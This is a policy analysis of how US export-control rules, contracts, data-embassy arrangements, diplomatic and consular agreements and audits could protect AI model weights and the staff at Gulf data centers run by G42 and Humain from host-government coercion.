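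### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and introduced the first export controls on the weights of leading closed models. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three paragraphs of an annex on approved data centers, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*.

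The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would rescind the rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that the rule had not been legally rescinded by July 2026, although news reports often say it was. BIS had only told its officers not to enforce it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

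BIS doesn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, so no data center has had to meet its security requirements, including those on staff. An operator that cites these requirements as protection can't rely on them.

### Private assurances and unpublished conditions

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, along with a security agreement that the two companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The companies have not published its text. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that year that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its commitments and enforce those penalties through arbitration in London.

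Arbitration abroad helps Microsoft because it wouldn't have to go to an Emirati court to sue G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. But the agreement is between companies, so if an immigration officer held up a Microsoft engineer's permit, an arbitrator could order G42 to pay only if G42 had broken one of its own promises.

The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements attached to its November 2025 chip approvals for G42 and Humain. The Middle East Institute urged it to publish them so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build. The think tank suggested standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks of technology to restricted countries, but these would not have covered host-government pressure on staff.

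G42 says its compliance system provides "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse." According to Semafor, the company screens its customers and uses only hardware made in Western countries. G42 built the system partly to keep foreign governments out, in response to Emirati concern about data-access laws such as the American CLOUD Act. The system is reasonable evidence that G42 takes the risk of Chinese access seriously, but it doesn't show that G42 would resist a request from Abu Dhabi. Semafor's account relies heavily on a company spokesperson and names no outside auditor.

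### What the July 2026 rule changed

The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into a favored category, Country Group A:5, but kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The rule is therefore narrower than Just Security's description of it as lifting restrictions on exports of these chips to the UAE.

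| Recipient | Needs a license for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Covers their subsidiaries |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
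| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | They can apply to join the list |
| Humain and other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The rule doesn't change Saudi Arabia's position |

Because the government is on the list, stolen weights are more useful to it. An Emirati agency that obtained a model's weights could run the model on its own chips, without renting machines from G42 or explaining a purchase to BIS in a license application.

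The rule doesn't mention conditions on earlier licenses, but under BIS's general regulations, exporters and foreign buyers are "no longer bound" by conditions that applied only because of a license once the goods no longer need one. G42's obligations under the November 2025 approval therefore probably lapsed on July 10, when the rule took effect. This is an inference, because the conditions are secret, and it would not hold for chips whose license named an end user who isn't on the list. The same reasoning applies to licenses held by Microsoft, Oracle and the other listed American companies. BIS can still punish violations from before the change.

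Companies have good reason to switch from licenses to license exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check promptly whether shipments already under license could use an exception instead. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, which would give it fewer chances to ask about security.

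Even a listed company still needs a license to supply chips to a business headquartered in China. It also needs one if it knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company that supports military intelligence or work on weapons of mass destruction. American employees can break the law by helping with such work. None of these controls addresses Emirati pressure on staff, and the rule sets no conditions on staffing.

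The rule makes it easier to employ Emiratis in some technical jobs. The listed American companies can now share certain controlled technology with Emirati citizens under a license exception, if they meet its conditions. This helps the UAE train citizens to run the equipment, but it also removes one point at which U.S. officials might have asked who those citizens were and what they could access.

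### Saudi Arabia and the April 2027 deadline

Humain still needs licenses, so any conditions in its November 2025 approval should still apply. This gives the US government more formal power over staffing at Humain's sites than at G42's, although the Abu Dhabi campus is more likely to host a frontier model first. The difference may not last, because Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other Gulf states.

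G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027, if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, though they can apply to keep it. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a U.S. company means. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Majority American ownership would give Washington more oversight of G42 as the landlord, but it would not change who issues residence permits in Abu Dhabi.

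If the approval expires, new shipments will need licenses, and BIS could attach new conditions to those licenses. The regulation that ends the old conditions has no clause reviving them, so chips delivered earlier might stay free of those conditions. A lawyer should check this for each shipment.

The deadline is Washington's best opportunity to ask for staff protections, because G42 will want something the Commerce Secretary can refuse. The secretary decides requests to join the list within 30 days, consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The names on the list can therefore change quickly, so an assessor should read the current list rather than the July version.

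### What a contract can bind

A contract between the operator and the owner can cover the building and the companies' own conduct. The owner can promise to stay out of the machine halls, to replace a guard at the operator's request, and to pass on any official inquiry about the operator's employees. The operator can reserve the right to withdraw its models at any time without paying a penalty. This right may be the most valuable, because an operator that would owe years of rent after leaving has a strong reason to ignore warning signs.

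These promises have two weaknesses. Local law may forbid the owner from telling the operator about an official inquiry, and a contract can't override that law. The operator would also struggle to prove that the owner had helped the state pressure someone.

A better clause would depend on facts that are easy to establish. For example, it could let the operator suspend service without penalty if two people with sensitive access were under exit bans at the same time, whatever the reason. Bans over ordinary debts would sometimes trigger the clause, so the owner would probably demand a short waiting period. The clause would also give the owner a commercial reason to ask the authorities why the bans existed.

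Choosing a free zone's courts doesn't remove the host state's leverage over staff. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, has its own courts and applies English common law to business disputes, but federal criminal and immigration law still apply there, as in other free zones.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where the host country agrees to treat another country's data as outside its normal legal reach. The first such agreement, made in 2017, let Estonia keep copies of its government's most important records in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter or search the premises.

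A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers of local data centers keep their data under their own country's law. In February 2025, France and the UAE announced plans for "virtual data embassies" in each other's countries. The plans covered the infrastructure but not the legal status of the people who would run it.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator went further with its draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025. The draft proposed three arrangements:

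- A private hub would serve a foreign government alone, under an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would let a company run a site under a foreign country's law, again with that country's agreement.
- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country.

The Saudi draft law left privileges and immunities to be settled in agreements between states. It would not by itself stop Saudi police from arresting a technician, and an agreement could protect the servers without protecting the people who work on them. An assessor should check whether the kingdom has enacted the law and read any agreement made under it.

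A private developer such as OpenAI would also need a government to act for it, because it can't sign a treaty itself. Protection for a hub holding the American government's own data would not necessarily extend to a commercial model in the same building. Even full protection for the premises would not cover staff elsewhere, so police who can't enter a machine hall could still wait for the administrator at his apartment.

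### Whether staff could have immunity

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars a host state from arresting or detaining diplomats, a protection that data center staff lack. The convention extends most of this protection to an embassy's technical staff and their families, unless they are citizens or permanent residents of the host country.

The United States couldn't simply put a company's engineers on its embassy's staff list. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects people who work for a diplomatic mission, and running a commercial data center isn't a diplomatic function. Immunity would stop an exit ban but not a threat of removal, because the host can refuse to accept a member of the embassy's staff without giving a reason. Immunity would help Emirati and Saudi employees least, because a state rarely gives its own citizens immunity from its own courts.

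A special treaty could give staff a narrower immunity for acts they perform at work, which many officials of international organizations already have. It would prevent prosecutors from charging staff over a repair photograph or network notes, but not over an unpaid loan or an old social media post. A host state could fairly object that a broad immunity might protect an engineer who was spying. Gulf governments are unlikely to grant immunity to hundreds of private employees, and it would be a mistake to make a site's security depend on it.

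### A bilateral agreement on arrests and departures

The two governments could more realistically agree on how the host treats staff whom it arrests or confines. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations already entitles a detained foreigner to contact his consulate "without delay," but it doesn't specify a number of days. A 1980 consular convention between the United States and China requires each country to report the arrest of the other's citizen within four days and to allow a consular visit within two days after that.

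Matthew Hedges waited 44 days for his first visit from a diplomat. The American-Chinese timetable would have required one by the sixth day. A Gulf agreement would also need to guarantee detainees a private conversation with a diplomat, which Hedges did not get.

China's use of exit bans shows what such a text can miss. The 1980 convention sets deadlines for people under arrest or detention, while someone under an exit ban is free to walk around Shanghai. An agreement for Gulf data centers should therefore include these points:

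- The host notifies the worker, his employer and his consulate of any arrest or exit ban within 24 hours.
- A consular officer can meet a detained worker alone within 48 hours.
- A judge must approve each exit ban and give the reason in writing. If the reason is a debt, the employer can end the ban by depositing the money with the court.
- A residence permit stays valid until the authorities decide on its renewal, and a refusal gives the family at least 90 days to leave.

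The last point matters most for quiet coercion, because an automatic extension would take away most of the value of delaying a renewal.

The host would almost certainly insist on an exception for state security, which could be broad enough to cancel the promise. A sensible compromise would let the state hold a suspect on security grounds but still require the 24-hour notice in every case. That would let the operator close the worker's account on the first day, which is the step it most needs to take.

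The agreement should cover everyone who works at the site, whatever their nationality. If it protected only Americans, officials could pressure an Indian engineer instead. The operator should register all 148 people at the example site, including the cleaners, so that the host can't tell from the list whom to threaten.

A treaty would make some threats less credible and the consequences of being caught worse, but it would not stop an official from making a threat in private and denying it later. If it lowered the chance of the state trying coercion from 10 percent to 7 percent, the estimated risk of losing the weights that way would also fall by 30 percent. The UAE might accept such terms in exchange for G42's continued place on the approved list. Without a link to something it wants, the UAE would have little reason to keep the agreement in a difficult case.

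### What an auditor should ask for

A promise in a license, contract or treaty is useful only if someone can tell when it has been broken. The auditor who checks for this should live outside the Gulf and work from the record copies stored abroad.

| Promise | Evidence to request | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody living in the Gulf can copy the weights | A list of privileged users by employer and place of residence, with nights spent in the Gulf, checked against the system's own list of accounts | An account missing from the list, or a user who has in practice moved there |
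| Two approvers live under different governments | Approval records showing where each person was | One sensitive act approved by two people in the same country |
| The landlord stays out of the machine halls | Door and badge records, with the employer of each visitor | One entry without an escort from the operator |
| Contractors send only vetted people | Each supplier's payroll and roster, compared with badge use | A badge used by someone who never passed the checks |
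| The host reports arrests and exit bans on time | The date of each event, notice and consular visit | Late notice, or a case that the operator learned about from a relative |
| The host doesn't delay permits selectively | Renewal times for sensitive staff and for colleagues of the same nationality | Longer delays for sensitive staff that nobody can explain |
| License conditions protect the site | A lawyer's list of the conditions that still bind each shipment | A lapsed or voluntary condition presented as a legal duty |

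The auditor should examine the list of privileged users most closely because it is short enough to check completely. They should read it outside the host country and leave no copy at the site.

For longer records, the auditor can take a random sample, but it has to be large enough to catch rare violations. If 2 percent of a year's approvals broke the two-country rule, a sample of 20 would have a 33 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰), so finding none would be weak evidence of compliance. A sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance.

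The developer should automatically withdraw the model's keys if someone in the Gulf can copy the weights or if the landlord's staff have entered a machine hall alone, and keep them withdrawn until it knows what happened. If a permit is late or a roster is missing, the developer should ask why before deciding whether to act.

The host or the owner may also refuse to let the auditor in. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* provides a useful precedent. When BIS checks a foreign buyer before granting a license, it takes into account a host government's refusal to allow the check. If an inspection is blocked, the auditor should record the promise as broken until someone independent has seen the evidence.
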